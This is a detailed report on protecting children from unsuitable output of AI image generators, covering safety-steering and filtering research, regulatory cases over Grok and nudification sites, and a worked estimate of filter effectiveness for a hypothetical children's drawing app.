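μ = min(1, s × |e_p − e_S|) where e_p − e_S < λ, and 0 elsewhere

The symbols mean:

- **e:** the noise estimate that the software finally uses at this step.
- **e₀, e_p and e_S:** the model's estimates with no prompt, with the user's prompt and with the list of unwanted concepts.
- **w:** how strongly the picture follows the prompt, usually about 7.5.
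- **γ:** the safety correction, which pushes the picture away from the unwanted concepts.
- **μ:** the size of the correction, from 0 to 1, worked out separately for every number in the estimate.
- **s:** how quickly the correction grows, from 200 in the weakest setting to 5,000 in the strongest.
- **λ:** the threshold for applying the correction. A higher λ changes more of the picture.

(The published equation has "max" instead of "min", apparently by mistake, since the paper describes μ as capped.)

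Suppose at one point in the picture e₀ is 0.1, e_p is 0.3 and e_S is 0.4. Ordinary guidance gives 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.6. With s at 1,000 and λ at 0.01, μ is 1 and γ is 0.3, so the corrected result is 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.65. The prompt was moving the picture toward the unwanted concepts, and the correction reverses that movement. The software can also wait a few steps before applying the correction, to preserve the overall composition.

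Schramowski and colleagues made ten images from each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at each of four strengths.

| Steering | Images judged inappropriate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

The researchers thought most of the remaining 9% were false alarms. FID, a measure of image quality, got steadily worse at stronger settings, but in a user study about 64% of judgments rated images from the maximum setting at least as good as the originals.

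Later comparisons found smaller gains. In tests for *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the strong setting cut the rate on I2P from 38% to 18%. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a drop from 44% to 22% for the maximum setting. That paper's own method learns when to intervene, with a reward for attractive pictures and a penalty for each intervention. It had the lowest rates in nearly every setting across three versions of Stable Diffusion, and the advantage remained with a classifier not used in its training.

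One experiment from 2022 comes unusually close to testing accidental exposure. Schramowski and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using prompts made of a nationality followed by "body", such as "nigerian body". A pupil might type something similar for homework. On average, 35% of the images contained explicit nudity, and for Japan the share was over 75%. Strong steering cut the average to about 9% and Japan's share to 12%. The researchers chose this wording to expose the model's biases, so the rates are a poor guide to typical prompts, but the reduction shows that steering can work when the prompt requests nothing sexual. Steering can do this because it responds to the developing image as well as to the words.

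Steering also suits a service with users of different ages, because the provider can change its strength for each account without training another model. For nudity, the medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the stronger settings tended to add something more like a dress. Schramowski and colleagues suggested combining the maximum setting with an image filter for sensitive uses, such as those involving children.

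Many of these techniques fit older models best. Early versions of Stable Diffusion feed the prompt into the picture through separate layers, where it is fairly easy to intervene. Newer models such as FLUX and Qwen-Image are diffusion transformers, which process words and picture together. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these newer models that needs no extra training. It uses attention heads, the components that link words to parts of the picture. Some heads respond strongly to particular concepts. The method records how strongly each word in the prompt activates every head, compares that pattern with those of known risky and safe concepts, and weakens the influence of words that look risky.

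Zhang and colleagues' suppression method reduced the share of risky images on sexual test prompts from 100% to 45.9% in FLUX and to 38.0% in Qwen-Image. In FLUX, 33.4% of images from the blood prompts still showed blood, and 52.3% of images from the horror prompts were still risky. The method outperformed six others, so these results are good by current standards, but the remaining rates are far too high for a children's service to rely on this protection alone.

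### Setting limits for each user

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes a single model with different limits for different people. The researchers invented 1,000 user profiles that included age, gender, religion, and mental and physical health. They then used a language model to guess which of seven kinds of content, such as violence or sexuality, each user would want to ban. They banned three other kinds, including illegal activity, for everyone.

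The training data consists of 44,100 preference pairs. For each unsafe prompt, a language model wrote a safe version of the same scene, and an image model generated an image from each prompt. The preferred image depends on the user's profile. For example, a violent image is preferred over the peaceful version only if the user allows violence. When the original prompt is safe, the safe image is always preferred.

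The original model stays frozen, and a small adapter adds the user's limits:

Z′ = A_t + A_u

A_t is the prompt's usual influence on each part of the picture, A_u is the influence of the user's profile, and Z′ is the combined result passed on to the rest of the model. Each profile is stored as 4,096 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. Generation becomes roughly 6% slower.

Training compares the adapted model with a frozen copy of the original. For each picture in a pair, the software measures how much the adapter has changed the error in the model's noise estimate:

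Δ = change in error on the preferred picture − change in error on the rejected picture

It then adjusts the adapter to minimize Δ, so that the model becomes relatively better at producing the picture this user would accept.

The main tests used five of the profiles. The strictest profile was of a five-year-old girl with an intellectual disability, for whom all seven categories were banned. These are some of the results for Stable Diffusion XL, with SafetyDPO as an example of a method that sets the same limits for everyone.

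| Version | Unsafe, new dataset's prompts | Unsafe, I2P | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0% | 31.2% | 5.90 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.5% | 29.6% | 5.37 |
| Profile of a permissive 35-year-old | 39.0% | 18.3% | 6.05 |
| Profile of a strict 19-year-old | 15.8% | 7.4% | 5.69 |
| Profile of the five-year-old | 9.6% | 5.1% | 5.51 |

The adapter clearly responds to the profile, and the pictures for the five-year-old lost only a little visual appeal. But the share of her pictures that a broader automated judge flagged as unsafe rose from 12.4% to 35.2% when the prompts involved harmful concepts missing from the training data. The same judge flagged 12.5% of pictures made from ordinary photo captions, so many of the pictures in the 12.4% may have been false alarms.

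Age and the other personal details mattered less than the list of banned content. In a separate experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the original model's unsafe rate was 78.5%. An adapter given only the personal details reduced it to 51.2%, one given only the banned and allowed categories reduced it to 29.4%, and one given both reduced it to 26.6%. A provider could therefore get most of the benefit by writing a list for each age group, without collecting anything about a child's religion or health. The paper recommends explicit settings over guesses from demographics, to avoid stereotyping.

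The paper doesn't mention any real minors taking part. Three experts checked 300 of the image pairs, and experts also compared 120 of the automated judge's decisions with their own. A language model guessed the five-year-old's preferences, which are simple because everything is banned. The tests don't show whether the model could distinguish what suits a nine-year-old from what suits a 15-year-old, which is the harder problem for a service like Paintjar.

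### Prompt and image filters for comparison

Filters around the model vary enormously in quality. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that between 2% and 99% of adversarial prompts got past commercial filters, depending on the filter and the type of prompt. At most 5.48% got past the paper's own system in the tests. That system checks the encoder's summary of the whole prompt, and if the summary looks unsafe, it removes the unsafe part and draws the rest. This would suit children, who may word a request carelessly and learn nothing when a filter returns a black square. All the harmless prompts in the test still produced a picture.

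*PromptSafe* (2025) compares methods from across the chain on sexual prompts from I2P, with one classifier judging all the images.

| Method | What it changes | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nothing | 72.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Training data, among other things | 48.8% |
| UCE | Weights, by concept erasure | 13.9% |
| SafeGen | Weights that shape the picture | 2.5% |
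| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | Generation, by steering | 44.8% |
| SafeGuider | The prompt's embedding, if it looks unsafe | 11.4% |
| PromptSafe | The prompt, with a learned safety addition | 2.0% |

All these percentages match whole numbers of images out of 201, so SafeGen and PromptSafe may differ by only one image. The ranking is also unstable. UCE looks effective here, but when the personalized safety paper tested it on removing seven broad categories at once, 39.5% of I2P images were still unsafe, slightly more than the original model's 38.0%. Schramowski and colleagues' classifiers flagged only 35% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images in I2P's sexual category, about half the share in this table. Most of these comparisons come from researchers promoting their own methods, so a large improvement in one paper is weak evidence until another group reproduces it.

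For harmless prompts, the most useful filter checks the finished picture. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses a reasoning model for this and blocks any image that the model judges to break OpenAI's policies. A filter can also apply different limits by age. When OpenAI (2025) added image generation to GPT-4o, it said it would try to stop users it believed were under 18 from creating some kinds of age-inappropriate content.

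Rewriting every prompt is a blunter option. *SPOT* instructs its rewriting model to describe a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, even if that changes the mood the user wanted. This may suit a four-year-old, but it wouldn't work for a 12-year-old's project on the Black Death.

### Whose idea of "unsafe" do the benchmarks use?

The standard benchmarks mostly test whether a model resists prompts for content that adults would find offensive or dangerous. One of them, I2P, has seven categories that researchers still relied on in 2026: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals as nudity and deliberately allowed other provocative images. Lingerie pictures like those from Adobe's school software would have passed that check, though the team's second, broader classifier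 might have caught some.

Newer benchmarks aren't necessarily better suited to children. *FVH-Bench* (2026) looks beyond obviously harmful images, but it scores whether an image achieves an intended harm and how usable it would be for that purpose. Those criteria make sense for forged documents but not for images that might frighten a child, such as a scary clown. Zhang and colleagues say that the company running the model decides what counts as "risky", so a company could write a definition for each age group. *SPOT*, which uses a picture-book standard, is a rare test designed with young children in mind, but one standard can't cover everyone from four to 17.

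Much of the missing evidence would take little effort to collect. Researchers already generate many images from harmless captions to measure quality (30,000 per model in Friedrich and colleagues' case), but they usually score them for realism and match to the caption, and seldom for suitability for children. About 4,700 images from each version of the model would be enough to reliably detect a mitigation that cut the rate of unsuitable images from 1% to 0.5%. Running the same check on prompts that children typically write would be even more useful.

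## What have regulators done about image generators?

No regulator appears to have penalized a general-purpose image generator for showing a child an unsuitable picture after a harmless prompt. Regulators have so far issued penalties for missing age checks and the misuse of children's data. The largest case concerns sexualized pictures that people made with Grok. By early December 2026, at least five authorities had opened investigations and two American states had sued, but the case had apparently led to no fine.

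### Millions of pictures in eleven days

Grok has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter a photo and it posts the result publicly. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) describes Virginia's lawsuit, according to which X gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI made Grok and owned X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Many users then asked the account to undress women and children in real photos, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

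There are two main estimates of how many sexualized pictures resulted. One comes from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026), which used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran 525,000 of the 4.4 million images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.

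The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. AI-assisted analysis marked 12,995 of the images as sexualized, or 65%, which implies about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, and CCDH scaled this up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made:

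(101 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

With sampling error alone, the estimate of 23,000 images could range from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualized" matters more, because CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear, as well as sexual positions and fluids meant to look sexual. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but some may not meet the legal definition. CCDH's count would also have included Musk's own bikini picture, since neither estimate could distinguish images made with consent from those made without it.

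These percentages describe what people asked for, so they don't measure how Grok responded to harmless prompts. But because the account replied in public, a 14-year-old scrolling through X could also see the pictures by accident, as a result of a stranger's prompt rather than their own.

### What X changed, and what it left alone

X restricted the Grok account's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), and the number of images fell sharply. Virginia argues that the change simply made the abuse profitable.

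On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. Removal was also slow, and 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January.

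Five months later, in June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), a French report on an investigation by Wired. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, disputes that it tolerated any of this. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes its statement that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The January changes were quick, but they are weaker evidence of good design, because a provider that had tested photo editing before launch would have found such an obvious use.

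### Ofcom sets the children's duties aside

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It set out to examine X's duties under the Online Safety Act to tackle illegal content, including fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and to protect children. On protecting children, it would examine whether X had assessed the risks to them before making significant changes and whether its age checks kept them from seeing pornography.

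On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to concentrate on illegal content, so that it can make progress "in a timely and efficient way" (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). For now, it is not investigating whether X met its duties to assess risks to children, protect them from harmful content, or let users report and complain about it.

In explaining the decision, Ofcom described a fault it had found in X's age checks. The fault let accounts that had not been verified as adult open age-restricted pornography, but only under specific conditions. It was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then decided to focus on the remaining duties.

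The decision doesn't clear X, because Ofcom made "no findings" on the children's duties and may return to them if new information emerges. Ofcom also hadn't reached even a provisional decision on illegal content when it published the update, nine months into the case. It planned another update before the end of the year.

This is a defensible use of limited staff. Sexual pictures of real children, the most serious part of the case, are still under investigation, and the maximum fine is the same for either group of duties. British children also got a working age gate without waiting for a ruling. But repairing the gate doesn't settle whether X considered, before it switched on image editing for everyone, what Grok might show children. A ruling on that question would have been the first guide to how the children's duties apply to a generator inside a social network. Other companies may also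 conclude that a quick repair is enough to end the part of a case that concerns children.

Ofcom's case covers X as the platform where the pictures spread, but much of what Grok makes in private falls outside the Act. In *ICO & Ofcom investigations into Grok*, Tajuddin, Bell and Ludlam describe this as a gap that may let the maker of the technology escape the attention given to the distributor.

### Data protection inquiries reach the developer

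Data protection law partly fills that gap, since it applies to anyone who decides how to use a real person's photo, even if the result is never posted. The ICO (2026) opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built safeguards into Grok's design to prevent harmful manipulated images. When it opened the investigations, it had not reached a view on whether either company broke the law. Tajuddin and colleagues, writing after June, describe the investigations as continuing.

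Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a similar inquiry on 17 February. It is the lead regulator for X across the EU because the company's European business is based in Ireland. The inquiry covers the basic principles of the GDPR, the legal grounds for using the photos, data protection by design and the duty to carry out an impact assessment. The last may be the easiest to decide, because it depends on whether the company has a dated assessment of photo editing. The regulator does not appear to have issued a decision yet.

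Both inquiries concern the people in the pictures. Neither regulator has said that it is examining what Grok shows to children who use it.

### Did X assess Grok at all?

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their services, and to send the European Commission a separate report before adding a feature that could significantly change those risks. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026 into whether X met these requirements for Grok. It also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts.

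Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. She concludes from the companies' legal and technical links that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and so belonged in the reports, though X might argue that it is a separate service. Her argument seems strong for the Grok account, which posts on X under its own name, but less clearly right for Grok's separate website.

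Her other criticism, which concerns children more directly, is that the reports treat the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform. One report classes the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Such an assessment could accurately describe who can use the platform but leave out what a new image tool would show them.

The case was still undecided on 3 December, more than ten months after it opened. Vergnolle fears that if the Commission can't act on such plainly illegal content, it will struggle with more contested harms. Those would include lawful but unsuitable pictures.

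Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is investigating a question similar to the one Ofcom set aside. In *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026), the regulator announced on 8 September that it would examine whether X's age checks keep children from pornographic and extremely violent videos. It will also examine X's parental controls, which may be ineffective and hard to find. This is its first formal investigation under the Irish code, and the maximum fine is €20 million or 10% of annual turnover, whichever is greater. The investigation is not about Grok and covers only video, so still pictures from an image generator fall outside it.

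### American states turn to consumer law

California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI in the week of 12 January. On 16 January he ordered the company to stop creating sexual images of minors and of people who had not consented, and to stop helping others create them. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing to comply. The letter relied on criminal law, the state's unfair competition law and a civil law on sexual deepfakes. A lawyer quoted in The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after avalanche of complaints* (2026) thought X and xAI were also breaking AB 621, a deepfake law then two weeks old. California appears to have announced no penalty since.

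The state's design code, much of which the courts have blocked, is not among these laws. Virginia and Oregon, which sued on 23 November, also used laws other than design codes, in their case consumer protection statutes. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. It also says that Grok's published instructions told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage.

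These are allegations, and OPB notes that both lawsuits rely heavily on news reports. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total will depend on what the court counts as one violation, such as a misleading announcement or each separate picture.

Some of the people depicted are suing too. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, brought a High Court claim against xAI in June. According to Clubic, SpaceX estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a document for its stock market listing. That is far more than any regulator has yet demanded, so the lawsuits may give the company a stronger reason to change than the investigations do.

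### A nudification site without age checks

Ofcom's fines against Itai Tech, which runs the nudification site Undress.cc, are the clearest example of a penalty against an image generator. Ofcom began investigating the company on 9 May 2025 because the site seemed to have no effective age checks. Itai Tech ignored a formal request for information in June and supplied it only after Ofcom issued a provisional decision in September. On 20 November, Ofcom (2025) fined the company £50,000 for the missing age checks and £5,000 for the late information.

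Itai's fine was low by Ofcom's standards. Slaughter and May, a law firm, compares it with fines of £1 million for AVS, a pornography company, and £800,000 for Kick Online Entertainment, both over age checks. Ofcom wrote in the Itai decision that exposing children to harmful content may justify higher penalties than other breaches, but that it would judge each case separately. It gave Itai credit for blocking British users soon after the investigation began, but held the company's slow replies against it.

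Itai Tech had already applied to be removed from the British company register when it was fined, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*. The company paid the fine, and Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the case closed on 15 January 2026.

The case confirms that the age-check duty applies to software that makes pornography as well as to sites that host it. But the duty protected children only as possible users. If Undress.cc had installed good age checks, it would have met that duty even while adults kept using it to make fake nudes of anyone, including children. Other laws forbid such pictures, and Britain has since made it a crime to supply the tools.

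On 15 January, three days after opening the X case, Ofcom opened a similar investigation into Novi, which runs the companion chatbot site joi.com, to find out whether the service lets children reach pornography without proper age checks (Ofcom, 2026). SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) puts the site's audience in late 2025 at nearly 6.5 million users a month, of whom between 100,000 and 300,000 were in Britain. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) still listed the case as open in June. A decision in the Novi case would be a more useful precedent than Itai Tech, because people visit a companion service for conversation as well as for sexual content.

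### Nudification services leave Australia

Australia's eSafety got a comparable result without a fine. In September 2025 it formally warned a British-based company, which it didn't name, that its nudification services were breaking Australia's rules on child sexual exploitation material. In November eSafety announced that three of the company's services, among the most widely used nudification services, had withdrawn from Australia. The three had received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians and had featured in cases involving pictures of school pupils.

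A warning backed by a possible penalty of A$49.5 million was evidently enough to make the services withdraw from Australia. The withdrawal protects Australian pupils from classmates who would have used those sites, but not from anyone who uses a VPN or another tool, and the services can still operate in other countries.

eSafety announced at the same time that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. People who upload models there must now take steps to limit their misuse for child sexual exploitation material. This may prove the more important change, since it reaches the makers of adapters and fine-tuned models. Its value depends on whether Hugging Face enforces the terms.

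### Imgur, Snap and children's data

Two British data protection cases show how the ICO responds when it finds or suspects that a company has failed to protect children. Neither case is about an image generator, but the same duties apply to image generators.

In February 2026 the ICO fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. The company had not checked users' ages, had used the data of children under 13 without a parent's consent, and had not carried out an impact assessment. Imgur had blocked British users in September 2025, after the ICO told MediaLab that it intended to issue a fine, but MediaLab was still responsible for what had happened before then.

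The ICO treated children's risk of seeing harmful content as a consequence of this misuse of data. That supports the view that the Children's Code can help protect children from unsuitable images, at least where a company has ignored basic requirements.

In October 2023, the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice over My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat, because Snap seemed not to have properly assessed the risks to users, including those aged 13 to 17. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case without a penalty in May 2024. By then, millions of people had been using My AI for about a year. Other companies could conclude that they can launch a product first and complete the risk assessment when asked.

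### The cases side by side

Dates are those of the final decision where there is one, and otherwise of the opening of the case.

| Date | Regulator | Service | Duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | ICO | Snap's My AI | Assess data protection risks | Closed without a penalty after a new assessment |
| November 2025 | Ofcom | Undress.cc (Itai Tech) | Age checks for pornography, reply to an information request | £55,000, paid, and British users blocked |
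| November 2025 | eSafety | Three nudification services | Prevent child sexual exploitation material | Left Australia after a warning |
| January 2026 | Ofcom | X, including the Grok account | Protect users from illegal content | Open |
| January 2026 | Ofcom | X, including the Grok account | Assess risks to children and protect them | Set aside in October with no finding |
| January 2026 | California | Grok | Do not create or help create illegal sexual images | Order to stop, no penalty announced |
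| January 2026 | Ofcom | joi.com (Novi) | Age checks for pornography | Open in June |
| January 2026 | European Commission | X, including Grok | Assess and reduce risks | Undecided on 3 December |
| February 2026 | ICO | Imgur | Use children's data lawfully, assess risks | £247,590 fine |
| February 2026 | ICO | X and xAI, over Grok | Use personal data lawfully, build in safeguards | No decision announced |
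| February 2026 | Data Protection Commission | X, over Grok | Same, plus an impact assessment | No decision announced |
| September 2026 | Coimisiún na Meán | X | Age checks for adult videos, parental controls | Open |
| November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon | Grok | Do not mislead or harm consumers | Lawsuits filed |

The finished cases mostly involve small companies with obvious failings. Itai Tech, for example, had no age checks, and its only product was fake nude images. Cases against large general-purpose services take longer because the regulator has to decide how much protection was enough, and those companies can afford to argue about it.

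### Two companies have paid their fines

Even when a case ends in a fine, the company may not pay it. By 6 October, Ofcom had issued 31 fines worth more than £7 million to 11 providers, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee (Griffiths, 2026). Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total fined.

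Itai Tech accounts for £55,000 of that. The other £80,000 matches the penalty in Ofcom's *First Time Videos LLC non-confidential Confirmation Decision*, which concerned two pornography sites. Ofcom's *Investigation into whether First Time Videos LLC has failed to comply* shows the case closed on 30 September, so First Time Videos very probably paid the £80,000.

Most of the fined companies are abroad and have no British assets to seize. Griffiths adds that some register in places that require little information about owners, and that a foreign court may not recognise a British judgment. Itai Tech was registered in Britain, which may help explain why it paid its fine. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site or cut off its payments and advertising, but not just because a fine is unpaid. Ofcom has suggested that Parliament change this, and also let it seek orders against sites that have blocked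 British users but could easily let them back in.

Enforcement can work even when fines go unpaid. AVS missed the deadline for paying its penalties but introduced age checks on all 18 of its sites under investigation, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance*. For children, the age checks matter more than the money, but fines still need to be collectable to deter other companies, especially any that could earn more by ignoring the rules until Ofcom finds them. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay because they are more likely to have assets in Britain, but this is largely untested, since Ofcom's early fines went mostly to smaller services.

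### Why harmless prompts have produced no case

Grok's pictures were public, so journalists and campaigners could collect thousands of them within days and estimate the scale of the problem. Nobody outside the company that runs a drawing app can do that with pictures the app sends privately to a child. The child may tell no one, and a parent who complains has only one screenshot, which is poor evidence of a systemic failure.

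Regulators do not seem to have brought a public enforcement case after Shane Jones's 2024 letter about Copilot Designer or after the Pippi Longstocking pictures from Adobe's school software. No regulator established how often either tool had failed before.

Regulators could find out by using their powers to demand information, as Ofcom did with X, but a provider may never have run the necessary tests.

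Virginia may have the most promising existing claim. It accuses Musk's companies of "misrepresenting" that they had safeguards to protect consumers from exposure to harmful sexualized images. The claim doesn't depend on who typed the prompt or whether the picture was illegal. If it succeeds, a state could use the same argument against a company that advertises its generator as safe for children but has never checked whether it is.

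## Do model-level mitigations meet the legal duties?

A safer model helps providers meet many of the duties that apply to image generators, but it is rarely enough to meet one by itself. The table groups the duties by what a provider has to show.

| What the duty depends on | Examples | What a safer model shows | What the provider still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service can make | UK age checks for pornography | Pornography is rarer | Prevent it across the whole service, or check ages |
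| Whether the safeguards are good enough | Australia's age-restricted code, the EU AI Act's bans | One safeguard works, if the tests resemble real use | Add filters and settings, keep testing, fix failures |
| Whether the provider did certain work | Risk and impact assessments, records, complaints | Very little, though the test results belong in the assessment | Write the assessments, keep the records, answer complaints |
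| How the provider uses children's data | The Children's Code on profiling and default settings | Nothing | Change the settings and the use of data |

### When can a service say it "cannot" make pornography?

In Britain, a private generator that can't make pornography doesn't have to check ages. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) says the provider of a general-purpose tool should find out whether it can make pornography and, if it can, add safeguards that "secure the outcome" of preventing it. A ban in the terms of service is not enough. Ofcom suggests blocking certain words in prompts, checking outputs with classifiers, removing pornography from the training data, and having testers attack the system to find weaknesses. Of these measures, only filtering the training data changes the model itself.

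Ofcom gives no figure for how much pornography is too much. In response to Ofcom's consultation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked about an open-source image tool that isn't meant for pornography but produces it from certain prompts. Ofcom's *Age assurance and children's access* replies that providers must assess for themselves whether their safeguards work. Bristows' *Age Assurance under Part 5 OSA* (2026) interprets the duty strictly, as covering tools that let users generate pornography "even if unintentionally".

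Testing can't settle the matter either. If Paintjar made 10,000 test images and none were pornographic, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 1,500 pornographic images in every 5 million.

Once the Act covers a service, the provider must ensure "by the use of" age checks that children are not "normally" able to encounter pornography. The word "normally" doesn't let the provider replace those checks with a better model. Ofcom also rejected requests to make the standard for age checks depend on proportionality. A generator that makes one pornographic image in a million therefore has either no duty to check ages or the same duty as a pornography site.

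Paintjar could still reasonably argue that a very low rate is good enough. None of the safeguards Ofcom suggests can guarantee zero, so suggesting them would be pointless if a single failure brought a service under the Act. But Ofcom hasn't endorsed that argument, and no decision has tested it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), the regulator was considering in February whether to investigate xAI over age checks on the stand-alone Grok service. Such a case might not help Paintjar much, because Grok offered sexual material deliberately.

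Under Ofcom's guidance, whether an image is pornographic is likely to depend on the image and its context, not on the intent of the person who uploads or views it. An image can therefore count as pornography even if a child's request for it was innocent. The lingerie pictures from Adobe's school software come closer to counting as pornography than the pupil's purpose alone would suggest, though they were probably still too mild.

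A generated image counts even if only the user sees it, "no matter for how short a time", and so does a blurred image that the user can click to reveal. An image filter therefore has to act before anything appears on the screen. If a service shows partial images during generation, it should check those as well.

### When are safeguards good enough?

Model-level mitigations have the clearest legal benefit in Australia, where lowering the risk that children will generate restricted material can remove the need for age checks.

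However, a good score on a benchmark of adult prompts provides almost none of the evidence a provider needs for its risk assessment. Under the eSafety Commissioner's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), the assessment must consider users' ages, how many children have active accounts, how likely a child is to generate restricted material, and likely changes to the service.

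According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), a generator needs a risk assessment even if its controls are good enough to keep it out of the "high impact" category. Such controls can, however, remove the age-check requirement.

eSafety gives no numerical limit for unsafe images, and its most useful statement about small error rates concerns age checks. It sets no minimum accuracy for them and tells providers to define acceptable error thresholds based on their risk, type of service and users. They don't have to eliminate all uncertainty. Paintjar could take the same approach to images by setting a maximum unsafe rate for each age group and explaining why it is low enough. It should record the limit before testing, because otherwise it could simply choose whatever rate the model happened to achieve. eSafety has not said that it would accept such a limit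 for images.

### Duties that no model can meet

A technical fix may not be enough to meet the legal duties. In its investigation of the companion chatbot company Novi, Ofcom is examining both the age checks and whether the company failed to make and keep a written children's access assessment, a formal judgment of whether children are likely to use a service. Retraining the model would not remedy such a failure.

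The records must also be specific. A British service that has to check ages for pornography must record which method it uses and how it considered users' privacy, and publish a summary. Australia's age-restricted code requires a provider that assesses its risk to use people with relevant skills and to record its method and the reasons for the result. The unlawful material standard from the Australian Government (2024) lets the regulator demand risk assessment documents and has rules on notifying the regulator of changes to features that generate high-impact material. A provider that replaces its model with a safer one might therefore still have to report the change.

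Complaints are harder to handle for generated images than for posts on a social network. Taylor Wessing notes that warnings attached to AI output don't satisfy the British duties, and thinks takedown and complaints systems are "almost certainly insufficient" for chatbots. Deleting a private picture does little for a child who has already seen it. A complaint is more useful if the provider reruns the prompt many times, measures how often the safeguards fail and fixes the cause.

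### One month on Paintjar

If 100,000 children each make 50 images on Paintjar in a month, they make 5 million in total. At the 1% unsafe rate estimated for unfiltered models, 50,000 of those would be unsafe, though the true number may be lower.

Paintjar gives everyone an image filter that catches 90% of unsafe images (90% recall). It also recognizes 95% of the children and gives them a stricter filter with 99% recall. The number of unsafe images that children see is:

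remaining = unsafe × [r × (1 − c) + (1 − r) × (1 − g)]

Here r is the share of children Paintjar recognizes, c is the recall of the children's filter and g is the recall of the general filter. The formula assumes that recognized and unrecognized children make similar images:

50,000 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10) = 725

The table compares this result with some alternatives.

| Safeguards | Unsafe images that children see in a month |
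|---|---|
| None | 50,000 |
| 90% filter for everyone | 5,000 |
| 90% filter, plus a 99% filter for recognized children | 725 |
| Same two filters, with a model that makes half as many unsafe images | About 360 |
| 99% filter for everyone, with the original model and no age check | 500 |

Paintjar fails to recognize only 5% of the children, but they see 250 of the 725 unsafe images, about a third, because each image they make is ten times as likely to be unsafe as one made by a child it recognizes.

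Assuming that a service recognizes 95% of children may be optimistic, particularly if it predicts age from behaviour. *Online Safety*, by another law firm, RPC, notes that Ofcom's guidance didn't recommend that method, because it can't estimate new users' ages. The children would see 1,850 unsafe images instead of 725 if Paintjar recognized only 70% of them.

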